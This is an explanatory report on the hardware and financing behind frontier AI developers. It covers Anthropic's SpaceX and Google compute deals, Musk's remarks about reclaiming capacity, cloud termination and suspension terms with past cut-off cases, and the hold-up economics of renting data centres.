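OpenAI does not owe these amounts yet, because providers usually deliver capacity in stages and its costs build up as each stage comes into service. Bernstein calculates that the known contracts would cost $614 billion by 2030 if all ran on schedule, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported $750 billion. Late construction, cancelled projects or changes in hardware purchases would reduce or postpone the spending. Outsiders know less about how firmly the contracts bind OpenAI, because most have no published cancellation terms.

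Oracle has to pay for the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them. On 20 November Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed by selling shares and bonds and through financing from its vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Its return still depends on OpenAI's ability to pay for years.

### Owners that also rent

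A developer with its own chips and data centres may still run short of computing capacity. Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is roughly $8,400 per GPU per month, compared with about $5,700 under Anthropic's agreement for Colossus 1. Alderson guesses from the price that Google is getting newer chips.

He gives two reasons why Google might rent from a competitor, and both may be true. First, GPUs are scarce and many new data centres are behind schedule, but SpaceX builds quickly. Second, Google is a major shareholder in SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public, so a large contract would have raised the value of Google's stake. Google also rents machines to Anthropic, which rents from SpaceX too, and all three companies make competing models.

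Microsoft, too, both buys and sells AI computing. AIStockWire ranks it as the third-largest buyer, with $70.9 billion of contracts, and Sean notes that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others is arriving late. A developer that rents from Microsoft may therefore be using machines that Microsoft doesn't own.

In China, Alibaba, like Google, has both a family of models and a large cloud business. DeepSeek differs because other companies can host its open models, so no single hardware owner determines whether those models stay available.

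### Financing companies that own the chips

Investors can finance chips by setting up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. The vehicle borrows money, buys chips, leases them to a developer and repays its lenders from the rent. If the rent stops, the lenders can typically take the chips to recover what they are owed.

The financing company that leases Google's TPUs to Anthropic works in this way. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging the financing company's debt in three layers of notes, of $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. The chips were reportedly going to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom's guarantee supports the residual value behind the senior notes. Such a guarantor covers some of the loss if the chips turn out to be worth less than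 the lenders assumed. Lenders may want this protection because used TPUs would probably have fewer buyers than used Nvidia GPUs.

Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic directly, and it has offered up to $42 billion of financing that Anthropic can use to pay its rent. If Anthropic ran into financial trouble, Broadcom could lose money as guarantor, lessor and lender at once. Cape Fear Advisors also mentions a larger vehicle for Anthropic, worth $63 billion and associated with a company called North Star.

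These structures let Anthropic use far more equipment than it could buy. They work because lenders trust its promise to pay. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a chain of shops that signs a lease for a mall before it is built, so that the developer can borrow against the lease. Normally, the vehicle that owns the chips has little control over the models they run. Its ownership matters most in a default, when its lenders may be able to take the chips back or lease them to someone else.

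### Where the dependence is concentrated

AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the buyers for 89% of that total. The 89% figure overstates their share of the world's AI computing because the tally excludes machines that Google, Meta and others own. The tally also counts "up to" amounts in full. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are the suppliers for a little over half of the total.

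The suppliers differ greatly in how much they need these customers. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of each of Anthropic's contracts with the supplier's own annual revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's contract per year, as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 4.1% |
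| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon could lose Anthropic's contracts without losing much of their revenue. SpaceX would lose a large part of its income, and Nscale's plans depend on its contract.

Competing suppliers often buy the same chips. SpaceX and most neoclouds rely on Nvidia, as do the hyperscalers for part of their capacity. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued in May that Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX showed that Amazon's and Google's chips were far from displacing Nvidia's in the largest projects. Later evidence is more mixed. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google now slightly exceeds the maximum value of its SpaceX contracts, and it plans to spend at least another $125 billion on TPU capacity. Anthropic may also have chosen SpaceX more for timing than for chips, because Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic needed capacity.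 Anthropic and OpenAI now also use AMD's GPUs.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture the main processors in their accelerators, so switching between their chips does not remove this dependence. If TSMC's factories stopped, existing data centres could keep serving models. But much of the capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI have ordered is not yet in service, and most of that would arrive late, whichever cloud company had promised it.

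## Is it true that Claude runs on Elon Musk's hardware?

The claim is partly true. Since May 2026, Anthropic has run some of Claude's work on machines that belong to SpaceX, which Musk leads and controls. It runs the rest on machines from Amazon, Google and other suppliers. SpaceX probably provided between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. That estimate assumes two companies' accounts describe the same payments, which neither company has confirmed. The published terms don't give SpaceX or Musk a say in how Claude behaves.

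### Why Anthropic rented Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train Grok, its own family of models, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The site passed to SpaceX when the two companies merged in February 2026. It already had a poor reputation. The gas turbines that powered it at first ran without air-pollution permits or pollution controls, on the argument that they were temporary. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called the choice of this particular data centre "a really bad look" for Anthropic.

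Anthropic was badly short of computing capacity. It had planned for growth of ten times a year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the announcement that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic announced the agreement on 6 May and expected to get all of Colossus 1's capacity within the month. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It also said the new capacity would directly benefit subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max. Because these plans are for people who use Claude themselves, Anthropic evidently meant to use the site for inference and not only for training. This is the best public evidence that people's requests run on SpaceX's machines.

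Musk said he was "ok leasing Colossus 1" because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer and larger site. Bloomberg later reported a less flattering reason, which *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. SpaceX's engineers had run into delays when they tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the site's ageing network and mixture of chips made the delays worse. Both accounts may be true, since a site that is awkward for training can still be good for inference.

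The deal was a reversal for Musk, who liked to call Anthropic "Misanthropic". In September 2025 he had written that winning was not a possible outcome for the company, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Now he wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and "was impressed" by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. In another post he compared the arrangement to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites and said SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Claude did things that hurt humanity.

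### How the price and the exit terms changed

On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed in its share sale documents that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic was paying for part of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1. Its co-founder Tom Brown said it would expand onto Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at Colossus 2 during June, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. By SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites, so the fee was roughly $3,850 per GPU per month. Dividing it by the GPUs at Colossus 1 alone gives about $5,700, which overstates the price.

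According to the prospectus, neither side could give notice during the first three months. On 28 May, Musk had described the arrangement as a 180-day lease, which is consistent with three months followed by 90 days' notice. He added that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

The following day, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States, asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing the agreements themselves. Companies don't have to publish ordinary business contracts unless their business is "substantially dependent" on one. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's lawyers, who replied on 1 June that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They also argued that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent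 with substantial dependence. SpaceX did not file the agreements, so outsiders know only the terms that each company chose, or was required, to summarise.

Anthropic and SpaceX kept amending the agreements until October. In September, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's filing that listed the agreements as worth up to $84.5 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). When Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, the maximum was $120.5 billion.

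| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion, before early discounts | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
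| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The notice period is still 90 days, but both companies now have to wait longer before they can use it. In early December 2026, neither can cancel under the published terms.

The end date is less certain. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic would not spend $120.5 billion until between late July and early December 2029. So either the companies have extended the agreements beyond May 2029, or the "up to" figure includes money that Anthropic will never spend.

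Musk has since explained why he doesn't mind short commitments. In October he said that SpaceX preferred to rent out capacity at close to the current market price because he expected its value to keep rising, according to *Anthropic要跑？* ("Is Anthropic about to leave?"), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. If he is right, SpaceX would earn more by renegotiating every few months than by fixing a price until 2029. The notice clause therefore has an ordinary commercial purpose, apart from anything Musk has said about humanity.

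### Does the contract have a "harm humanity" clause?

No known term of the agreements matches Musk's remark about reclaiming the capacity. He made it in a post on X, and neither company included it in the announcement. Fortune reported that it was unclear whether the contract included the condition, and Euronews (2026) also noted that nobody had confirmed it. Other outlets were less careful, such as NDTV, which wrote of an alleged "Humanity Clause" and suggested that Musk could evict Claude "in a heartbeat" if he found it too "woke".

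The published terms don't support that. Either company can cancel without giving a reason, but only in writing, after the initial period and with 90 days' notice. If Musk had decided in June that Claude was harming humanity, this clause would not have let SpaceX take back the machines before November. After the October amendments, the earliest date is April 2027 for one agreement and late May for the other.

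From then on, a special clause about harm would do little more than let SpaceX act faster. SpaceX could cancel because of something Claude had done, because another customer had offered more, or because Musk had lost his temper, all without having to prove anything. Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm and called this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". He is right about the risk, but it comes from the ordinary cancellation clause.

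Cloud contracts commonly forbid illegal or dangerous uses and let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the rules. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic may well have such a clause, and a lawyer could perhaps stretch it to cover "actions that harm humanity". Nobody outside the two companies can rule this out, because SpaceX has not published the agreements. Even so, such a clause would not amount to a right to reclaim the machines whenever Musk disapproves of Claude.

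Musk has also been inconsistent about when he would take the capacity back. In late May, three weeks after the post about humanity, he said SpaceX might do so if its own supply became "super tight", a reason unrelated to Claude's conduct.

In July, Musk reversed his position in reply to a user on X who had suggested that he could "kill" Anthropic by cutting it off. He said he had been "clearly wrong" about the company, which he now considered the leader in AI, as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported. He also promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly, even as a competitor", according to the Star-Telegram.

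That still allows the agreements to be ended with little harm, for example with long notice when Anthropic has other machines available. As evidence of good faith, Musk pointed out that Tesla stopped enforcing its patents against people who used its technology in good faith, and that SpaceX launches rival satellite systems without overcharging. Begeek responds that Musk has also sued OpenAI, and concludes that his word has some value but isn't enough on its own. A post on X protects Anthropic less than the non-cancelable period it obtained three months later.

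### Relations in November 2026

According to posts on X on 11 November, purportedly from a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, Anthropic would not keep the SpaceX capacity beyond mid-2027. Anthropic has not confirmed this. Musk responded that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that he expected things to go in the opposite direction.

The rumour is plausible. Anthropic could be free of both agreements by late May 2027 at the earliest, and it has said it intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes, based on the price and the notice clause, that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first. However, some of the replacement capacity depends on suppliers that have not yet found financing or sites, and Anthropic may still need SpaceX if they fail.

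A week later, at a conference held by *The New York Times*, Musk said that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) also reports the figure, which deserves some scepticism because Musk's company was looking for large tenants. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September. It plans to add about 10 gigawatts during 2027, and Musk wants to keep roughly half of its capacity for SpaceX's own use. That would leave about 6.5 gigawatts to rent to all its customers at the end of 2027. SpaceX could not provide Anthropic with another 10 gigawatts until later, unless Musk gave up much of SpaceX's own share.

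Musk's tone toward Anthropic still changes from week to week. At the conference, he called its people principled and hard-working, and Claude a great product. A few days earlier, he had mocked the company's fears about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

SpaceX has a financial reason to keep renting computing power to Anthropic. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, describes SpaceX as earning enormous sums from competitors it wants to beat. In August, Musk renamed a chat group of several hundred of his AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

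That is probably too high for the third quarter. SpaceX's whole AI business, including Grok, brought in $7.56 billion, or 52% of the company's revenue. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic accounted for 34.5%, and Google's monthly payments of $920 million did not begin until October. But by December the two customers should together be paying about $4 billion a month, so the statement may soon be accurate.

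### How much of Claude's computing happens there?

Neither company publishes the share of Anthropic's computing spending that goes to SpaceX, but it can be estimated from their accounts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, 51% of its $9.86 billion bill for computing and infrastructure, while SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5.03 billion. If that customer is Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported, and if almost all the short-term capacity is SpaceX's, then about half of Anthropic's computing spending went to SpaceX.

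The $5.0 billion and $5.03 billion figures nearly match, which is good evidence but not proof. Anthropic may count some of its SpaceX payments differently, or it may also rent short-term capacity from other providers. The monthly average of about $1.68 billion also fits, because it falls between the $1.25 billion agreed in spring and the $3.1 billion due once SpaceX has delivered everything.

Half of the spending doesn't mean half of the machines, because short-term capacity costs more per unit. Suppose it costs *k* times as much, and let *s* be its share of spending. Its share of capacity is then:

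(*s* / *k*) / (*s* / *k* + 1 − *s*)

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SpaceX earns about three times as much per megawatt from its first Anthropic deal as similar companies earn from their deals. With *k* = 3, SpaceX's share of Anthropic's capacity falls to about a quarter. The true ratio could be lower, because SemiAnalysis compares SpaceX with similar companies, not with what Anthropic pays Google or Amazon. Megawatts are also a rough measure of computing, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

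The share has probably risen since. A full quarter at $3.1 billion a month costs $9.3 billion. The last column below shows what would happen if Anthropic paid that while its spending on everything else stayed at the third-quarter level of about $4.9 billion:

| Price of SpaceX's capacity relative to the rest | Share of capacity, third quarter of 2026 | Share of capacity at the full SpaceX rate |
|---|---|---|
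| The same | 51% | 66% |
| Twice as high | 34% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 26% | 39% |

The last column is likely to be too high, because Anthropic's other suppliers are also delivering more. Amazon alone had promised nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis reports in another analysis that customers pay up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt for large amounts of capacity at short notice. At that price, the $37 billion a year that Anthropic will owe SpaceX buys about three-quarters of a gigawatt, and at a lower price it buys more. SpaceX would then be one of Anthropic's largest sources of computing, comparable to Amazon's new sites, but far from its only one.

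None of these figures measures the share of users' requests that run on SpaceX's hardware. Anthropic also uses its machines for training and experiments, and it doesn't publish how it divides each site between that work and serving customers. SpaceX's share of requests would be higher than its share of capacity if Anthropic trains mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips and uses Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers, and lower if it does the reverse.

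### SpaceX's machines or Musk's?

"Elon Musk's hardware" is shorthand for GPUs owned by a company Musk controls. He does not personally own them or rent them to Anthropic, whose agreements are with SpaceX.AI LLC, a company within SpaceX. SpaceX has had public shareholders since June 2026, and it has lenders and directors with their own interests.

Calling it Musk's hardware is reasonable for some purposes. As chief executive and controlling shareholder, Musk can presumably have SpaceX give notice to Anthropic, and nobody at the company is in a strong position to overrule him. But he has to act through the company, within its contracts. His posts on X neither amend those contracts nor count as the written notice they require. Other shareholders could object or sue if he gave up more than a third of SpaceX's revenue to settle a personal quarrel.

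SpaceX has arranged a $44 billion lease for Nvidia's next generation of chips, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027, according to 钛媒体. The financing company usually owns the chips until such a lease ends, so if Anthropic's work moves onto them, it may run on hardware that SpaceX itself is renting. The same article cites reports from late November that SpaceX and Tesla were close to agreeing a merger, which would put the data centres in a larger company with many more shareholders.

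Claude's behaviour comes from the weights that Anthropic trained and the instructions that Anthropic and its customers supply, so it is also a mistake to infer from any of this that Musk determines what Claude says. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that Musk was still criticising Claude in public in November, which would be odd if he could simply have it changed. Whether the owner of a machine could secretly tamper with a model on it is a separate technical question, and renting from SpaceX is no evidence that this has happened.

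### Can a user or Claude tell where a request ran?

Users have no public way to tell which data centre handled a particular request, and two messages in the same conversation may go to different places. Restricting the work to the United States doesn't rule out SpaceX's Memphis site. The speed of an answer is a poor clue because it also depends on how busy the machines are.

Amazon itself runs the copy of Claude that customers use through Amazon Bedrock, so their requests almost certainly stay off SpaceX's machines. For everyone else, only Anthropic's routing records are likely to show whether a request ran on those machines.

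Claude also cannot tell whose hardware it is running on. Its input doesn't normally include the hardware's location or owner, and the same weights produce much the same text in Memphis as anywhere else. When someone asks, Claude can draw only on its training data, its instructions and any web pages it can look up. A model whose training data ends before May 2026 may deny any connection with SpaceX, because there was none at the time. A newer model, or one that searches the web, can describe the agreements correctly, but it can only guess whether Colossus 1 is generating its current answer.

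## Can the hardware's owner cut the developer off, and when does the threat work?

A hardware owner can usually cut a developer off eventually, and their contract determines how soon. The big cloud companies' standard terms allow them to do it the same day. Large AI developers negotiate their own contracts, and at least one has obtained much stronger protection. The owner also loses rent if it cuts the developer off. The threat works best when the developer can't find other machines in time and the owner can quickly find another tenant.

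### Four ways to end the service

The simplest way for the owner to cut a developer off is to let the contract expire without offering another, which normally requires no explanation. The developer can anticipate this years ahead. Anthropic's contract with Google, for example, runs until July 2033. The owner can also honor the existing contract but refuse to sell more capacity. This is milder, but it can hurt a fast-growing developer much sooner, because a company whose usage doubles every few months soon has too few machines.

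Termination for convenience means ending a contract early without having to give a reason. In its standard customer agreement, AWS (2026) reserves the right to terminate "for any reason" with at least 30 days' notice. A customer that has paid its bills then gets another 30 days to retrieve its data. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic also have such a clause, with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

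To terminate for breach, a cloud provider must accuse the customer of one and usually give it a chance to fix the problem. AWS allows 30 days for this, but it can terminate immediately if the problem "is not capable of being remedied". Since September 2026, Google Cloud has also been able to terminate immediately if it "reasonably determines that the breach is incapable of being cured", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's exception covers only the customer's breaches. AWS may also terminate immediately to comply with government requests, which need not be binding orders.

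Suspension is the fastest way to cut a developer off. AWS can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could expose Amazon or someone else to liability, or seriously breaches the agreement. Every customer must follow AWS's acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, so a serious violation of that policy is also grounds for suspension, as is late payment. ConductAtlas summarises Google's terms as allowing suspension when a customer hasn't resolved a violation within 24 hours.

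Although a suspension is meant to be temporary, one lasting a few weeks could do most of the damage of a termination, because a developer's customers expect answers around the clock and many would switch to a competitor within days.

### What large developers negotiate

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is public because CoreWeave filed it with the SEC, with some passages withheld. The default is the opposite of AWS's. CoreWeave "may not suspend" OpenAI's service except for legal orders, outages that both companies have agreed on, events beyond CoreWeave's control such as wars and pandemics, and unpaid bills that OpenAI doesn't dispute. If a court order forces a suspension, CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge the order if OpenAI wants to.

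The contract is also unusual in that CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" if OpenAI or its users break CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, though CoreWeave can claim compensation for the resulting lawsuits. CoreWeave has given up the right that a cloud company would most naturally use to influence how a customer deploys its models.

OpenAI got better terms than Meta had in December 2023, as a comparison with CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta shows:

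| | AWS's standard terms | CoreWeave and Meta, 2023 | CoreWeave and OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider terminate without a reason? | Yes, with 30 days' notice | No such right in the public text | No such right in the public text |
| Time to remedy a breach | 30 days, with exceptions | Length withheld; none after repeated non-payment | Length withheld |
| Grounds for suspension | Security, liability, serious breach, non-payment | Emergency maintenance, security, legal orders, non-payment | Legal orders, agreed outages, events beyond CoreWeave's control, non-payment |
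| Breaking the acceptable use policy | Can lead to immediate suspension | Counts as a breach of contract | Leads only to a claim for compensation |
| After termination | 30 days to retrieve data, in some cases | Customer owes the remaining fees, less what CoreWeave earns by reusing the machines | CoreWeave keeps the service running for a transition period |

The withheld passages include a sentence in OpenAI's termination clause, and individual orders take precedence over the main agreement, so CoreWeave may have rights that outsiders can't see. Other developers may also not have terms this good. CoreWeave had few customers of OpenAI's size and badly wanted this one. Amazon and Google were under less pressure when they negotiated with Anthropic, and SpaceX insisted on a short notice period.

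### Companies that lost their cloud provider

Amazon's removal of Parler in January 2021 is the best-documented case. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had run on AWS since 2018. On 6 January, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. On 9 January, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account at the end of the next day because Parler wasn't removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. It went offline on the night of 10 January and sued AWS the next morning.

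Parler asked for an emergency order to restore the service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on 21 January in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler had argued that the contract gave it 30 days to remedy any breach, but the judge pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules. It had also conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm, which counted against it because courts reserve emergency orders for harm that money can't repair.

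The ruling didn't settle the lawsuit, but Parler needed servers more than an eventual verdict. On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*).

AWS's terms now allow it to terminate on these grounds only if the customer can't remedy the problem or hasn't done so within 30 days of being suspended. This change wouldn't have kept Parler online, because AWS can still suspend customers immediately. ConductAtlas found the same suspension wording in the August 2026 version.

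A customer did much better against Microsoft in July 2025. Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned it because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025), a publication on trade controls. Nayara then dropped its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Nayara says the court disposed of the case in its favour, but Microsoft had restored the services before the court could decide whether the suspension was lawful.

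Microsoft also withdrew services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in September 2025. *The Guardian* had reported on 6 August that the unit was storing a huge collection of intercepted phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. After a review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft is not a government and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. The cut-off came too late to have much effect on the stored calls, because the unit appears to have moved the data out within days of the article, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to use AWS instead.

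A provider can also cut a customer off by mistake. In 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, and caused a major outage. Railway complained that Google had suspended the account "incorrectly" (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). A developer with a large account could presumably expect more care, but it can't rule out a similar error.

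The outcome depended heavily on whether the customer had another willing host. Unit 8200 apparently had one, but Parler struggled to find one, probably because the posts that led Amazon to remove it also put off other hosts. A leading AI developer would be in a different position from both, because several cloud companies would gladly take it as a customer but few have hundreds of thousands of idle accelerators.

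No hardware owner is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer (a company that makes some of the most capable models). Musk came closest to threatening it publicly when he spoke of reclaiming SpaceX's machines from Anthropic, a remark he later softened.

The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring. These contracts are confidential, and under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, even the agreement's existence was confidential by default. A successful threat would also leave little trace, since the developer would give in and the service would continue. And developers have depended on outside machines at this scale for only a few years.

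### Hold-up and residual control

In economics, hold-up means using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has committed. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed the problem in a 1978 article on why companies buy their suppliers instead of contracting with them. In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, and the only other interested publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can demand a lower rent, and the owner does better to accept anything above $3,500 than to lose the customer. The $2,000 a day at risk is an "appropriable quasi-rent", the part of an asset's earnings that depends on one particular partner.

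The tenant exploits the owner in this example, and the same can happen in data centres. Nscale's plans depend on its contract with Anthropic. If Nscale builds the sites and Anthropic then asks for a discount, Nscale will find it hard to refuse unless the contract is watertight.

The developer becomes vulnerable when it has turned down other suppliers, tuned its software to the owner's chips and promised its own customers a certain level of service. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, June 2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, through duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower service. It shows no calculation, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more from SpaceX. But if moving cost that much, the owner could demand a one-off payment of roughly the same amount before leaving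 became cheaper.

A fixed price protects both sides while it lasts, but problems can arise when the contract nears its end, when one side can cancel, or when circumstances change in a way the contract doesn't cover. Klein and his co-authors' best-known example is General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. They argued that Fisher exploited the agreement when demand rose, for instance by refusing to build plants near GM's, and that GM bought the rest of the company in 1926 to escape. Ronald Coase re-examined the historical evidence and concluded in 2000 that this hold-up had never happened. If he was right, the companies' interest in continuing to work together may have been enough to prevent exploitation, despite GM's dependence on Fisher.

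Ownership of the hardware matters because no contract can cover everything that may happen over seven years. Someone has to decide what the contract leaves open, and in 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as the right to do so, which they called residual control. The owner of a data centre might decide, for example, which customer's machines to repair first after a power failure, or whether to give a vacant hall to the developer or a competitor. None of these decisions cuts the developer off, but together they can make its service noticeably worse. The developer would also struggle to prove that the owner had acted in bad faith.

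A careful contract leaves fewer of these questions open. CoreWeave can't change the agreed technical specifications of the machines it provides to OpenAI without OpenAI's written consent. If OpenAI refuses, the two companies must meet within ten days and find a reasonable alternative. The published text doesn't cover what happens if they fail.

Residual control also affects what companies do before any dispute begins. A developer that expects the owner to capture part of the benefit will spend less on adapting its models to that owner's chips, even when the two companies together would gain more than the work costs. Transferring the machines to the developer would remove this problem, but the former owner would then have less reason to improve the site. The developer has residual control over its weights, so the machine owner's ability to refuse to run the model doesn't give it the right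 to run the model for itself.

### How much is the threat worth?

Each company's alternatives affect the rent. Suppose a cluster is worth $4 billion a month to a developer before rent. The developer's next-best option, perhaps older machines elsewhere, would leave it with $1 billion a month after paying for them. The owner could rent the cluster to someone else for $2 billion a month.

The developer will pay at most $3 billion, since at any higher rent it would do better to leave. The owner won't accept less than $2 billion. An agreement therefore creates $1 billion a month for them to share, and if they share it equally, the rent is $2.5 billion. In general, with *v* for the capacity's value to the developer, *a* for the value of its alternative and *r* for the owner's re-letting price:

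rent = (*v* − *a* + *r*) / 2

| Situation (billions of dollars a month) | Value to developer | Developer's alternative | Re-letting price | Rent | Left for developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Developer has no alternative | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Glut of machines | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

When the developer loses its alternative, the rent rises by $500 million a month, or $6 billion a year, even though the owner has not improved the machines. In a glut, the developer can find good machines elsewhere and the owner has trouble finding tenants, so the rent falls to half of what a developer with no alternative pays.

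This is also why notice periods are valuable. A developer cut off without warning may have no alternative, but with a year's notice it can sign contracts, adapt its software and perhaps match most of what it has now. A longer notice period therefore weakens the owner's threat even if nobody ever gives notice.

The formula also shows when the owner would do better to leave than to bargain. If another company offers the owner $3.5 billion and the developer will pay only $3 billion, no rent can satisfy both sides. Threatening the developer is then pointless, because the owner gains more by leaving than from anything the developer would concede.

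Splitting the gain equally is an assumption, and a company that urgently needs an agreement will probably get less than half. A more basic objection is that an alternative may have no effect on the price unless it is better than the deal on offer, as Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986. If the machines stand idle during a dispute and neither company earns anything from its alternative until it walks away for good, the two have $4 billion a month to divide, and an equal division sets the rent at $2 billion. Neither company can do better than that by leaving in any of the three situations in the table, so the rent is $2 billion in all three.

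The first formula fits better when both companies can use their alternatives while they negotiate. This is plausible for inference, since the developer can move some requests to other clouds and the owner can rent out machines for short periods. It is less plausible for a large training run that needs the whole site. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to which way the rent moves, but the amounts are only rough.

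### Conditions instead of money

The owner can ask for a concession instead of the extra $0.5 billion in rent. Suppose that after the developer has lost its alternative, the owner leaves the rent at $2.5 billion but asks the developer not to offer a coding product that competes with the owner's. If this costs the developer $0.5 billion a month in profit, the developer keeps $1 billion (4 − 2.5 − 0.5), the same as it would with a rent of $3 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to prefer either arrangement.

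The owner will want the condition only if the condition is worth more than $0.5 billion a month to it. Suppose keeping the product off the market is worth $0.8 billion a month to the owner. The condition then creates a further $0.3 billion for the two companies to share, so the owner can accept a rent of $2.35 billion. Each company is then $0.15 billion a month better off than with a rent of $3 billion and no condition. The people who would have used the coding product lose out, but they have no part in the negotiation.

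Owners with the same bargaining power would use it differently. An infrastructure fund that owns a building has little interest in what a chatbot may discuss, so it would ask for money. A cloud company with its own models might care a great deal about which products its tenant launches, and an owner with strong political opinions might care about the model's answers. Competition law may forbid some conditions on products or answers, particularly when the owner is dominant. Such conditions are also harder for outsiders to notice than a rent increase, which eventually appears in a company's accounts.

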